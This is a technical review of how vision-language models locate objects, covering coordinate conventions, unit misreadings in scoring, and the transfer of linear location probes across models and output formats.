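The draft finds the right object slightly more often, but the digits place the edges more exactly, possibly because the model can attend to the image again before each digit, with the rough position already written, while the draft has to fit the whole box into one vector. If so, some of the precision arises only during writing. Training also affects the gap. In an earlier version with a third as many training steps and fewer trainable parameters, the gap at 0.9 was about 16 points, and it shrank to 4 because the drafts improved.

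Only 0.02% of the drafts match all four written numbers, but an exact match is far too strict a test of agreement. Processing two images at a time instead of one changed 48.9% of the written boxes, almost always by about two units on one coordinate.

Overlap is a better measure. Talha tried a rule that uses the written box if its IoU with the draft is at least 0.3, and the draft otherwise. Accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 89.3% to 89.6%, so the draft was right a little more often when the two boxes were far apart. A small network that could also use the draft's confidence and the number of passes did no better overall. Disagreement between the boxes is a sign of a possible error, but it is little help in identifying which box is wrong.

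Agreement also doesn't prove that both answers come from the same internal location. Both depend on the same image, weights and training boxes, so they should usually agree even if the model computes them by partly different routes.

### Was the location there before training?

The best way to test whether the location signal existed before fine-tuning is to freeze the model and train only the added network. In *Jag*, this reduced accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 by more than 60 points on every dataset, to below about 30%. At first sight, fine-tuning seems to have created nearly all of the signal.

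Yet the original model already wrote correct boxes for 63% to 84% of the phrases, depending on the test set. It must have been able to find the objects, but the location was either missing from the one vector that the network received or not in a usable form. That isn't surprising, because at the last input token, the last layer only has to predict how the answer starts, which could be a bracket. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to put the location in that vector before it starts writing the answer.

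An experiment in *LOCUS* supports this explanation. Talha left the model's processing of the image unchanged and adapted only what comes after it. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the predicted boxes were almost as good as usual at an IoU of 0.5 (87.4% against 88.1%) but much worse at 0.9 (33.6% against 45.7%). The original image vectors therefore contain enough to find the object roughly, but training has to change them for one vector to give precise edges. Writing digits depends much less on that change, losing only 2.7 points at 0.9.

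Wu and colleagues also froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the pointing network and the special tokens. ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy was 22.9%, compared with 1.6% when the original model wrote coordinates and 40.7% when they trained everything. They conclude that the original model already understood screenshots well and mostly lacked the mapping to coordinates. That is plausible, but the added part has 103 million parameters and its own attention layer, so it may do some of the searching.

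A failed readout can also be misleading. Talha trained only on the RefCOCO datasets, which have few small objects. On Objects365, a photograph dataset which has many, the trained model's predicted boxes were correct for 0.0% of the smallest quarter of targets, and its written digits were correct for 6.2%. The original Qwen3-VL-2B wrote correct boxes for 61.8% of the same targets. Judging by the trained model alone, one might wrongly conclude that this architecture can't locate small objects.

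### Middle layers of a frozen model

*Analysis-by-Proxy* (Baron, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence from a model that was not fine-tuned for the test. It studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B inside an image editor, which uses the model's last-layer output from a single pass without having the model generate any text. In 200 scenes with several similar objects, the model wrote a correct box in 89.0% of cases when asked for one, but the editor changed the right object and nothing else in 57.5%.

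Small transformers, one for each layer, were trained to predict the box from the frozen model's activations, to show where the model represents the location. Those that read a middle layer learned faster and placed the box's center more accurately than the one that read the last layer. Another transformer, which read layers 15 to 24 together but only at the tokens of the editing instruction, learned fastest. It had no access to the image tokens, so the activations at the instruction tokens must already have contained the location. Most of its attention went to a few tokens, usually those that name the object or its place. The most useful layer varied from one request to another.

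The small transformer was trained to predict boxes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had written in a separate run, so it learned the model's answers, including its mistakes, rather than the true locations. This doesn't explain the advantage of the middle layers, because every layer had the same targets. The result also shows that the middle layers contain information about the box the model would write.

But predicting the written box doesn't show what produces it. The layers are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that blocking attention to the object harms this model's written boxes most in layers 16 to 23. Still, the small transformer has six layers of its own and could combine clues that the model never combines when it writes.

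A direct test would be to change the activations in layers 15 to 24 until the small transformer's box moves 100 pixels to the right, then have the model write its answer. If the written coordinates also shift right by about 100 pixels, both readouts depend on the same information. If they don't change, the small transformer has found a location that the model's own answer doesn't use.

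## What happens when a model meets an unfamiliar coordinate convention

A model can find an object and still get a low score if the prompt or the scoring program uses a coordinate frame that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model trained on the 0–1000 scale has to locate the left edge of the example box, at x = 300 pixels. If the prompt gives no unit, the model writes 268, and a program that reads this as pixels counts the edge as 32 pixels off, which is a scoring error. If the prompt specifies pixels and the model still writes 268, it has failed to follow the instruction. In both cases, converting 268 to pixels gives the correct position. Conversion doesn't help if the model responds to the request for pixels with 340, which is wrong on both scales. The model may have tried to answer in pixels with a readout that works well only in the frame it learned in training.

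### Nine places in words and numbers

In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Alfredo Frontera Del Valle used multiple-choice questions so that the answers contained no coordinates. He showed models 200 COCO photographs and asked which cell of a 3 × 3 grid a named object was in. The prompt listed the nine cells in shuffled order, and the model answered with an option number.

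Only the description of the cells changed between prompts. For a photograph of 640 × 426 pixels, the middle-right cell was described as "middle-right", (533, 213) in pixels, or (833, 500) on a scale from 0 to 999. Both numerical prompts explained where the origin was and which way the axes ran, and the pixel prompt also gave the image size. Every object's center was well inside its cell, so slightly resizing the image couldn't move the center into another cell.

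| Model | Words | 0–999 values | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Flash version of September 2026) | 94.5% | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The two Qwen models differ by a single photograph when positions are expressed in words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by 39 points with pixels, and Qwen3-VL-4B leads by 54.5 with 0–999 values. Each does better with the convention its developers documented for it. A benchmark that used only one of the numerical conventions would therefore rank the model documented for that convention far above the other.

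The other models fit this pattern less well. InternVL3-2B scored only 19.0% with 0–999 values, although its developers also use a 0–1000 scale. It may be too small to use coordinates well in any form, or it may have learned the scale only for boxes between special markers. Gemini lost 15.5 points with pixels, but the scoring program couldn't parse 5.5% of those answers, and without them the loss was 11.1 points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored poorly even with words, and its five-point loss could be due to chance.

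Qwen3-VL-4B's trouble with pixels persisted in two variations of the test. On a 4 × 4 grid, it scored 26.0% with words and 7.5% with pixels, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The main experiment compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, but using 8 bits widened the gap between words and pixels from 48.5 to 52.0 percentage points. The study has no results at full precision.

In a second task, the prompt gave a location and the model had to choose the object there from six options. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 96.0% when the location was in words and 92.5% when it was in pixels, and Frontera Del Valle concludes that a coordinate in the question reduces accuracy only slightly. The photographs are weak evidence for this, because a model could often find the answer by checking which of the six objects is in the picture at all. One prompt, for example, lists a fork, a kite, a bottle, a microwave, a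 baseball glove and a donut. The score was still 93.5% when the prompt put the wrong name beside the pixel location.

His synthetic images are a better test because they contain four colored squares that the model has to tell apart by location. On these, accuracy fell from 96.7% when the location was given in words to 76.7% when it was given in pixel coordinates. When the model had to choose the location, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 42.5%. Pixel coordinates therefore seem to cause trouble in both the question and the answer choices, but more in the answer choices.

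### Numbers read in the wrong unit

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 5.0% with 0–999 values, less than half of what guessing would give, which suggests a systematic mistake. Frontera Del Valle first tested whether the model was flipping, rotating or shifting the grid, but none of ten such patterns explained more than 19% of the answers. At an outside reviewer's suggestion, he then tested whether the model reads the 0–999 numbers as pixel coordinates.

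Suppose a microwave is centered at pixel (533, 213), in the middle-right cell of the 640 × 426 photograph. The correct option is (833, 500), but in pixels that point lies outside the image. The nearest option in pixels is (500, 167), which is 57 pixels away and stands for the top-center cell. A model that locates the microwave perfectly but reads the options as pixels will choose top-center.

For each photograph, he worked out which option such a misreading would favor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option on 53.0% of trials, against 11.8% expected if its choices were unrelated to the misreading. The favored option was correct on only 2.5% of trials. In a 640 × 426 photograph, a misreading leads to the correct cell only for some objects in the top row, which explains how the model could score below chance.

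The 53.0% is also close to the most one could expect, because the model picks the right option only 59.0% of the time when the options really are in pixels. So it probably interpreted nearly all the 0–999 lists as pixels, the unit it was trained on, even though each prompt stated the scale.

Qwen3-VL-4B makes the opposite mistake, but less often. If it reads pixel options as thousandths of the image, the same microwave is at (833, 500) on its usual scale, so it chooses the nearest option, (533, 355), which is bottom-right. It made the choice this misreading predicts on 28.0% of trials, compared with 11.4% expected. If it misread the options consistently, the rate should be closer to 60%, its accuracy with real 0–999 values.

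The other models showed no sign of this confusion of units. InternVL3-2B chose the misread option on 10.5% of trials, against 10.2% expected, and neither Gemini nor GPT-4o chose it significantly more often than expected in either direction. The confusion therefore doesn't explain why Gemini does worse with pixels.

Misreading was the eleventh explanation he tried, and he tested it as an afterthought. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference between 53.0% and 11.8% on 200 photographs is much too large to be explained by the number of explanations he tried. A bigger limitation is that the models chose among coordinates listed in a prompt, whereas in ordinary grounding they write the coordinates themselves. A model could misread such a list and still write a box correctly in an unfamiliar unit, or read the list correctly and write the box wrongly.

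### Coordinates with the wrong names

To find out whether a model uses the coordinates at all, Frontera Del Valle attached a name to each one and then shuffled the names so that every coordinate had a wrong one. An option might read "(320, 213) [middle-left]", although that point is the center of the image. The model then has to follow either the coordinate or the name. He calls the result readership:

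readership = share of answers that follow the coordinate / share expected from guessing

Each Qwen model followed coordinates in the format it was trained on more than four times as often as guessing would, even when the name beside the coordinate contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-4B was trained on 0–999 values. Given those, it followed the coordinate on 45.0% of trials, or 4.05 times the guessing rate, and the name on 14.0%. Given pixels, it followed the coordinate on 16.0%, or 1.44 times the guessing rate, and the name on 25.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on pixels, followed pixel coordinates at 4.86 times the guessing rate.

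Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68.5% when given only the correct names, but 39.0% when each name appeared beside its pixel coordinate. The unfamiliar numbers seem to interfere with the model's use of the names.

Before running two more conventions, he registered a prediction that higher readership would go with higher accuracy. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with accuracy measured without any names attached.

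| Convention | Readership | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–999 values | 4.05 | 59.5% |
| Pixels | 1.44 | 20.0% |
| Percentages | 1.30 | 23.0% |
| Grid references, A1 to C3 | 1.26 | 31.0% |

Readership can show that a model uses a convention, but it doesn't predict how well. Both new conventions had lower readership than pixels, so going by readership, both should have scored below 20.0%. Both scored above that, and the one with lower readership scored higher. Frontera Del Valle's explanation is that readership also depends on how strongly the wrong name attracts the model, and that this attraction was strongest beside the grid references.

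Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy was 59.5% with 0–999 coordinates but 23.0% with percentages, even though both give a position as a share of the image's width and height. The percentage scale is just ten times smaller. The model's skill therefore seems tied to the scale it was trained on, not to normalized coordinates in general. It may treat 83 percent as 83 thousandths, but the study didn't test for misreading with percentages.

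### Boxes scored in the wrong unit

Reading a model's box coordinates in the wrong unit can hide nearly all of its ability to locate things. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, asked six models to box text that an attacker had added to a web page. When they read the answers as pixels, almost every model's IoU was below 0.01. After they converted each model's coordinates from its own convention, the best model's average IoU was 0.66, but Gemma-3-27B still did poorly, at 0.03.

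*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli et al., 2026) measured this effect for Qwen3.5 on medical images. In its 9,630 questions, the model has to compare several scans and draw a box around, for example, what has changed between them. None of the questions specifies a unit for the coordinates. The researchers scored the same answers twice, first reading the coordinates as pixels and then as positions on the 0–1000 scale. Answers without a readable box scored zero.

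| Model | Average IoU, read as pixels | Average IoU, read as 0–1000 | Answers with a readable box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.6% | 6,368 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6% | 8.2% | 8,139 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0% | 13.1% | 9,630 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.6% | 13.3% | 9,466 |

Without written reasoning, the scores rise by a factor of five or more when the boxes are read on a 0–1000 scale, so most of these boxes probably used that scale. The questions didn't specify a unit, so this didn't go against the instructions. Even when read on that scale, only 7.6% of the 27-billion-parameter model's boxes reach an IoU of 0.5, while the same model averages 77.2% after fine-tuning on this kind of task. The unit therefore explains only a small part of the original model's poor result, which comes mostly from the difficulty of comparing the scans.

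With reasoning switched on, the choice of unit made no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model. A third of its answers contained no readable box, and many of its better object-tracking answers repeated a box from the question.

Units are only one source of scoring errors. Frontera Del Valle found five mistakes in his own scoring that made capable models look incapable. In one, SmolVLM-2B seemed unable to name colors because the scoring program looked for "green" and the model had answered "Green". In another, a commercial model returned nothing because its reasoning used up the eight-token output limit. He found all five by reading the raw answers, because the scores alone looked like those of a weak model.

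Adapting the prompt and the scoring to each model's convention, as Tang and colleagues did, prevents mistakes about units but not the others.

### Models without a stable convention

Sometimes researchers can't find a coordinate format that fits a model's output. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, tested 25 models on 1,005 difficult descriptions, using a prompt that specified the order of the four numbers but no unit. They left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 because these models' boxes were displaced and distorted whether read as pixels or on a 0–999 scale, and they could not find another format that worked. For Gemini 2.5, they only had to put the vertical coordinate first, which measurably improved its accuracy.

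In one of their examples, the correct box around a plastic stool is 544, 1102, 940, 1498, and GPT-5 wrote 320, 600, 520, 760. Read as pixels, the two boxes don't overlap. Multiplying GPT-5's numbers by 1.85 gives 592, 1110, 962, 1406, which has an IoU of 0.63 with the correct box. GPT-5 may therefore have answered in pixels of a smaller copy of the image, but the factor is fitted to this one box, so the match is weak evidence. No single factor brings the answers from Claude and Grok close to the correct box, because they put the stool much too far to the left relative to its vertical position.

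Coordinates from later Claude models are easier to interpret. One conversion is enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but when an image is large, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes gives coordinates for the original and sometimes for a shrunken copy. In their October 2026 probes, Shi and colleagues had to guess which image each answer referred to. They assumed it was the original if any point lay outside the shrunken copy. Otherwise, they chose the image in which more of the points landed on dark ink, a method that works for line drawings but wouldn't work for photographs.

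Gemini 4 mixes units instead. Shi and colleagues gave it 34 architectural drawings and 60 floor plans, and asked for the pixel coordinates of every copy of a certain symbol. In 14 of the 94 answers, some coordinates were above 1000 and could only be pixels. The others were mostly on the 0–1000 scale. The table shows recall (the share of symbols the model marked closely enough) for different ways of reading the answers and for different versions of the request.

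| Unit requested | How they read the answers | Drawings | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | all as pixels | 27% | 2% |
| Pixels | all as 0–1000 | 38% | 35% |
| Pixels | as pixels if any coordinate is above 1000, otherwise as 0–1000 | 53% | 35% |
| 0–1000 | as 0–1000 | 85% | 50% |

Choosing a unit for each answer recovers only part of the loss. The images were up to 1,600 pixels on the longer side, so an answer in pixels can stay below 1000 if all the symbols it lists are far enough to the left and top, and the rule then assigns it the wrong unit. Some answers may also switch units partway through, and Gemini 4 may mark symbols less accurately when it has to use pixels. The recall figures can't separate these causes. But changing two sentences of the prompt raised recall from at best 53% to 85%, so the drawings themselves weren't the main problem.

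Gemini 3.8 also switches between the two units from image to image when its reasoning mode is on. Shi and colleagues note that newer models recognize small objects better and can handle more at once, but their use of coordinates hasn't improved in the same way.

### Ignoring the instruction or being unable to follow it

If a model's answer is correct on its usual scale instead of in the requested unit, we can tell that the model found the object, but not whether it could have used that unit.

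There is evidence that Gemini 3.8 can give coordinates in pixels. When the image contained a single black dot, the model located it to within about a pixel, whether the prompt asked for pixels or the 0–1000 scale. On drawings and floor plans with many symbols, it answered on the 0–1000 scale even when the prompt asked for pixels. Since it can produce pixel coordinates in the easy case, it is failing to follow the instruction in the hard one, perhaps because searching for symbols leaves less capacity for the conversion.

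Qwen3-VL-4B looks more like a model with a limited readout. In the multiple-choice test with pixels, 20.0% of its answers were correct and 28.0% matched the misreading, so at least 52% were neither. If it had simply ignored the stated unit, far more answers should have matched the misreading. It located the objects well enough to choose the right words, and the prompt gave the image size, so it had the information it needed to convert (533, 213) to (833, 500). It apparently couldn't use that information reliably. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mistakes are closer to those of a model that ignores the stated unit.

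Some larger models also have difficulty converting between frames. Shi and colleagues tested four models that could zoom in on part of an image. To report where an object was, a model had to convert the object's position in the enlarged crop to a position in the whole image, and two of the four failed at this.

A model can report something different from what it found even when the units don't change. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes an image with 173 shapes. GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly, but the totals it gave in the same answer added up to 188. So a wrong number in the answer is poor evidence that the model failed to see the object.

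Training can change the unit a model answers in. Dukre and colleagues tested their models on MedSG-Bench, an existing benchmark that scores boxes in pixel coordinates. Their fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models do well on it, so they apparently learned to answer in pixels, although the original models mostly used the 0–1000 scale. The fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, which also taught the models the medical task, so it is unclear how many it would take to change only the unit.

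Prompting might achieve something similar without training. Frontera Del Valle used only one wording for each convention and didn't test a longer instruction that spells out the conversion. One could ask Qwen3-VL to write a box on its usual scale first and then, in the same answer, multiply each value by the image's width or height and divide by 1,000. If both boxes are correct, the model can do the conversion but doesn't do it without explicit instructions. If only the first is correct, the model has trouble with the conversion itself.

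## Why probes for location transfer poorly between formats

Researchers might train a linear probe to read an object's left edge from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL, which writes pixel coordinates, and then want to use it in a model that writes on the 0–1000 scale. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a location probe still works when only the model's coordinate format changes. Few studies even compare the accuracy of different formats. In September 2025, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit noted that nobody had yet compared discretized and raw coordinates in depth.

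The claim that location probes transfer poorly between formats is an inference from how the formats and the models work. The strength of that inference depends on what "transfer" means.

### Reusing, translating or retraining a probe

A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is an activation vector, w a list of weights and b a constant. The simplest transfer test keeps w and b fixed and changes only the prompt. For example, researchers could train the probe while a model answers in pixels, then test it while the same model answers on the 0–1000 scale.

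Part of that test would be uninformative, because in most of these models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the image usually comes before the request. The activations at the image tokens are then the same whichever unit the request names, so a probe that reads them can't get worse. Only the activations at the request and answer tokens can differ. Even at those tokens, the model may keep using its usual unit, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly seemed to do in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*. Researchers would have to sort the runs by the unit the model actually wrote in, which can change from image to image, as Shi and colleagues found with Gemini 3.8.

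A second procedure translates the probe for use in another model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this with text models. One runs models A and B on the same neutral inputs and fits a map from B's activations to A's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Substituting this into the probe for model A gives

w · h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + (w · c + b)

so the translated probe has the weights Mᵀw. The map comes from inputs without labels for the concept that the probe reads. The translated probe can therefore work only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map happens to match. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a similar map to carry probes for text classification from a language model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million.

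The third procedure trains a new probe on the second model using the same method. Most studies that probe several vision-language models do this. If both probes succeed, location can be decoded from both models, but the two probes' weights may be unrelated.

A probe's weights will almost certainly fail when reused on a separately trained model, for reasons that have little to do with coordinates. Translated probes might fail because of the format, but there is less reason to expect this. There is hardly any reason to expect retrained probes to fail, as long as the researchers choose the right layer and tokens.

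### When a change of units is only a rescaling

A probe predicts positions in the units of its training labels, which can differ from the units the model writes. For example, researchers can train a probe to predict pixel coordinates in a model that writes coordinates on the 0–1000 scale, or the reverse.

The normalized value n is the pixel value x multiplied by 1000/W, where W is the image width. When all images have the same width, rescaling w and b by this factor turns a pixel probe into an equally accurate probe for the 0–1000 scale. When widths differ, no single rescaling works for all images, because the factor is 0.893 for an image 1120 pixels wide and 0.446 for one twice as wide. One can still convert each probe output separately using the image's width, but this only helps if the pixel probe is accurate.

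A linear probe can recover an edge's position perfectly on a 0–1000 scale but fail to recover it in pixels from the same activations. Suppose that half of the images are 1120 pixels wide and half are 2240, that the edges are spread evenly across both, and that the activations encode only u, the edge's horizontal position as a fraction of image width. A probe for the 0–1000 coordinate, n, is then perfect, because n = 1000u. The best linear probe for pixels is 1680u, because the average width is 1680. For a box whose left edge is at u ≈ 0.268, this probe predicts 450 pixels at both widths, but the correct values are 300 and 600.

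Adding the width to the activations helps less than one might expect. The best weighted sum is now

x ≈ 1680u + 0.5W − 840

which gives 170 and 730 pixels, still 130 off in each case. The exact answer is the product of u and W, and a weighted sum can't multiply two activations. Yet this probe would have an R² (the share of the variation in the target that it explains) of 0.92, which looks like success.

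The same problem arises in reverse if the activations contain pixel values and the probe has to give shares. A network could also compute and keep both quantities, in which case both probes would work. Training a probe for each target on images of varied sizes would therefore help show which units a model uses internally. Varying the sizes also has a practical reason, since Wang and colleagues argue that models become unreliable at different resolutions when they have to learn on their own how to turn position codes into pixel values.

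Translating between models has the same difficulty. If model A represents positions in pixels and model B represents them as shares of the image width, the map M would have to multiply by the image width, which a linear map can't do. A map fitted on images of a single size would seem to work perfectly but fail on images of a different size.

### Different directions, layers and tokens

Two models can represent the same quantity in the same unit and still need different probes, because they may encode it along different directions. For example, one toy model's activations might consist of two numbers, position followed by brightness, while another's have the same two in reverse order. A probe with weights (1, 0) would read position in the first model and brightness in the second. Training real models separately does nothing to make their directions match. Their activation vectors may also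 differ in length, as in Kosmos-2 (2,048 numbers) and Meta's LLaMA-3.2 (4,096). Two versions fine-tuned from one model, however, start with the same directions and may largely keep them.

The best layer for reading position also differs between models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, for example, could read the position of image tokens best at an earlier layer in InternVL than in the LLaVA models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) addresses this kind of mismatch in text models by letting each layer of one model correspond to several layers of the other.

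The content of a single token can change within a few layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues ran Qwen2-VL-7B on two images of three colored squares, with different colors and different questions, and copied the vector of the last input token from the second run into the first. Copying it at any layer up to 19 had no effect. When they copied it at layers 20 to 22, the model named the square in the first image that was in the same position in the row as the correct square in the second. From layer 23 on, it named the color from the second image.

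The last token seems to contain a position in the row for only about three layers, and after that it contains the answer itself. The corresponding layers are 18 to 21 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 22 to 25 in Qwen3-VL-8B. A location probe that works at layer 21 of Qwen2-VL-7B could fail at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B just because the last token doesn't contain the position yet.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read. *SpatialProbe* (2026) reads four sites: the object's image vectors as they enter the language model, the object's image tokens at a later layer, the object's name in the question, and the last input token. There is no particular reason to expect a probe trained at one of these sites to work at another.

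Wang and Xu provide the best evidence that the useful site depends on the form of the answer. They shifted the vector of the object's name toward a wrong quadrant of the image. When the models answered directly, the shift lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of ten models. When the models reasoned in writing first, the same shift had almost no immediate effect on which answer option was most likely. In some models, the location seemed to reach the answer later, through the last token before the answer. The shift still lowered the accuracy of the final answers by 13 to 16 points in three models, probably because it affected the written reasoning. The experiment compared two ways of answering a multiple-choice question, so it makes an effect of coordinate format more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

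### One step or several

The way a coordinate is written as tokens affects when the model needs its full value. When a model writes the left edge of the example box in digits, it takes several steps, and the last layer only has to predict the next token at each one. If the format uses one location token for each value, the last layer has to predict the whole value in a single step.

| Format | What the last layer must determine, step by step |
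|---|---|
| Pixels in digits | 3, then 0, then 0, then that the number ends |
| 0–1000 scale in digits | 2, then 6, then 8, then that the number ends |
| One token for each value | 268 |
| Kosmos-2 | cell 168, which fixes the row as well as the column |
| *PhysMoE* | a vector from which a small network computes 0.268 and 0.179 |

Suppose researchers train a probe on the last layer of a model with location tokens, at the step just before it writes a left edge of 268. The activation there must distinguish 268 from 269. At the same step in a model that writes digits, the last layer only has to distinguish the 200s from the other hundreds, so the exact value might be absent or in a form the probe can't use. At the next step, the 2 is already written and the model has to produce the 6.

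This argument applies most strongly to the last layer. Earlier layers may well contain the whole coordinate before the model outputs the first digit. *Jag* showed that a small network can predict the entire box at that point, though only after the model had been fine-tuned for it.

A coarse probe is also easy to mistake for a precise one. If coordinates are spread evenly from 0 to 999, a probe that gets only the hundreds digit right and guesses the middle of that hundred has an R² of 0.99, even though it can be off by 50 units. To compare digits with location tokens, researchers should report the typical error in pixels or the IoU of the decoded boxes.

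### Probes that transfer within one model

Cui, Prakash and colleagues have published the closest thing to a transfer test for location. Working only with Qwen2-VL-2B, they trained probes on the image vectors that enter the language model, using either What'sUp or COCO photographs. On new data, they used each probe to classify objects and to correct wrong answers by adding its direction to every image token. For each test, they used the fixed strength that worked best.

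| Probe | Used on | Objects classified correctly | Wrong answers corrected | With a probe trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left–right | COCO, left–right | 85.7% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| COCO, left–right | What'sUp, left–right | 92.4% | 32.4% | 43.2% |
| COCO, left–right | COCO, above–below | 60.0% | 33.3% | 35.2% |

Random directions corrected between 1.9% and 16.0% of the wrong answers, even when the researchers chose the best strength for each question separately. In a stricter version of the first test, they chose the strength using some of the wrong answers and measured the effect on the rest. The What'sUp probe corrected 46.9% of the remaining answers, compared with 6.2% for random directions. These percentages fit 15 and 2 corrections out of 32, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

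To test transfer between axes, the researchers treated "left" as "above" and "right" as "below". The left–right probe classified objects as upper or lower only slightly better than chance, yet steering with its direction corrected nearly as many answers as steering with an above–below probe's direction. The researchers suggest that the two axes share a component that means "first" or "second". If so, a direction can be useful for steering but not for classification, and testing only one of these can miss transfer that the other would reveal.

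The same paper also reports a case where probes fail to transfer even though the format stays the same. The researchers drew three squares in a row, shifted either left or right, so that the rightmost square of the left-shifted row was in the same place as the leftmost square of the right-shifted row. They trained probes on the vision encoder's activations to label each square left, middle or right. The table shows accuracy at two encoder layers.

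| Probe | Gemma 3, layer 10 | Gemma 3, layer 20 | Qwen2-VL-7B, layer 10 | Qwen2-VL-7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on both layouts | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Trained on the left layout, tested on the right | 2% | 8% | 49% | 59% |

The order of the squares was readable in both layouts, as the first row shows. But when the training images had only one layout, a square's place in the image predicted its label as well as its order did, and the probes evidently relied on place. They then mislabeled squares at the same place in the other layout. Gemma's score is below the 33% that a probe would get by calling every square "right", so its probes also gave wrong labels at places that hadn't appeared in training.

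A location probe's failure in a model with another output format is poor evidence that the model lacks location information. The cause could equally be that the probe's training data allowed several solutions and the probe found one that doesn't carry over.

The successful transfers don't show whether probes transfer between formats either. They stay within one set of weights, so the directions, layers and tokens are the same throughout. The answers were words, and the probes distinguished only two or three places, far fewer than a coordinate requires. The probes also read the image before the language model had processed it, so the requested format can't have had any effect.

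### Positions in charts

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) compared three models with retrained probes. They showed LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B scatter plots with up to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and color, and asked for the coordinates of specific points, such as the red triangle. Both axes ran from 0 to 8, and every point had whole-number coordinates.

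When the models had to list all the points, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy on the coordinates fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60% to 20%. InternVL3 stayed near 100%. To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained new probes for every layer on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others, whose points had combinations of x and y that weren't in the training plots.

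The probes found the positions with 100% accuracy in all three vision encoders. In the language models, accuracy rose gradually through the layers of LLaMA-3.2 but never reached the encoder's level. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and didn't recover, and it stayed fairly high in InternVL3. The researchers conclude that the handoff from vision to language is the bottleneck.

The drop is less clear than it looks because the probes read different parts of the models. In LLaMA-3.2's encoder, a probe received the vectors of all 1,601 patches, about two million numbers. In the language model, it received only the tokens of the text prompt. Position could still have been present in LLaVA-OneVision's image tokens, which the probes did not read. The model with the best-preserved positions also wrote the best coordinates. This match between the probes and the models' own answers is some evidence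 for the researchers' conclusion, but it comes from only three models.

The charts also show that a change of units need not hurt a linear probe. Chart coordinates run from 0 to 8 and count upward from the bottom, unlike either pixels or the 0–1000 scale, yet linear probes recovered them from the encoders without error. When the axes are always in the same place, a constant factor, a shift and a flip convert one frame into the other, and a linear probe can easily learn all three. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with images of varied sizes. It also doesn't compare coordinate formats, because the models all had to answer in chart units and also differ in their encoders, language models and connections between the two.

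### Decoded positions and drawn maps

A probe can also do much better than the model's own written coordinates. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and other simple shapes on a flat floor, and asked models to write each object's position as seen from above. Dan then compared these written positions with those that a linear probe read from each object's image tokens in two Qwen3-VL models.

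The depth-to-width ratio in the next table compares how far the objects spread away from the camera with how far they spread sideways, relative to the true scene. A value of 1 means no distortion.

| Model | R² of the probe for depth | Ratio, positions from the probe | Ratio, map the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, probe at layer 16 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, probe at layer 28 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

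The maps compress the scene to about a quarter of its true depth, but the activations contain enough information to recover the full depth. Dan shifted, rotated and uniformly scaled each map to fit the true scene before measuring the ratio, so a wrong unit can't explain the compression.

As Dan points out, the method partly explains the contrast between the probe and the model's map. The probe was trained on the true positions, and any probe trained that way gives a ratio close to 1, whereas the model had to draw its map without examples. A linear probe given only exact pixel measurements of the objects, and no activations, reached an R² of 0.87 for depth. The language model may therefore have received only what is visible in the picture, without working out the layout of the floor.

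Dan also tested whether the models use this depth information in their answers. For statements about which of two objects is closer, he swapped the objects' depths in the activations at their image tokens. At layer 12, swapping them at four times the natural strength reversed 6.7% to 8.8% of the answers, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for random changes of similar size. By layer 20, the effect had disappeared. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe in the table therefore reads depth at a layer where changing it no longer affects the answers, probably because the information has already moved to other tokens.

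Both models normally write on the 0–1000 scale, and each had its own probe, so *CueClash* doesn't test transfer between formats.

### A matched experiment

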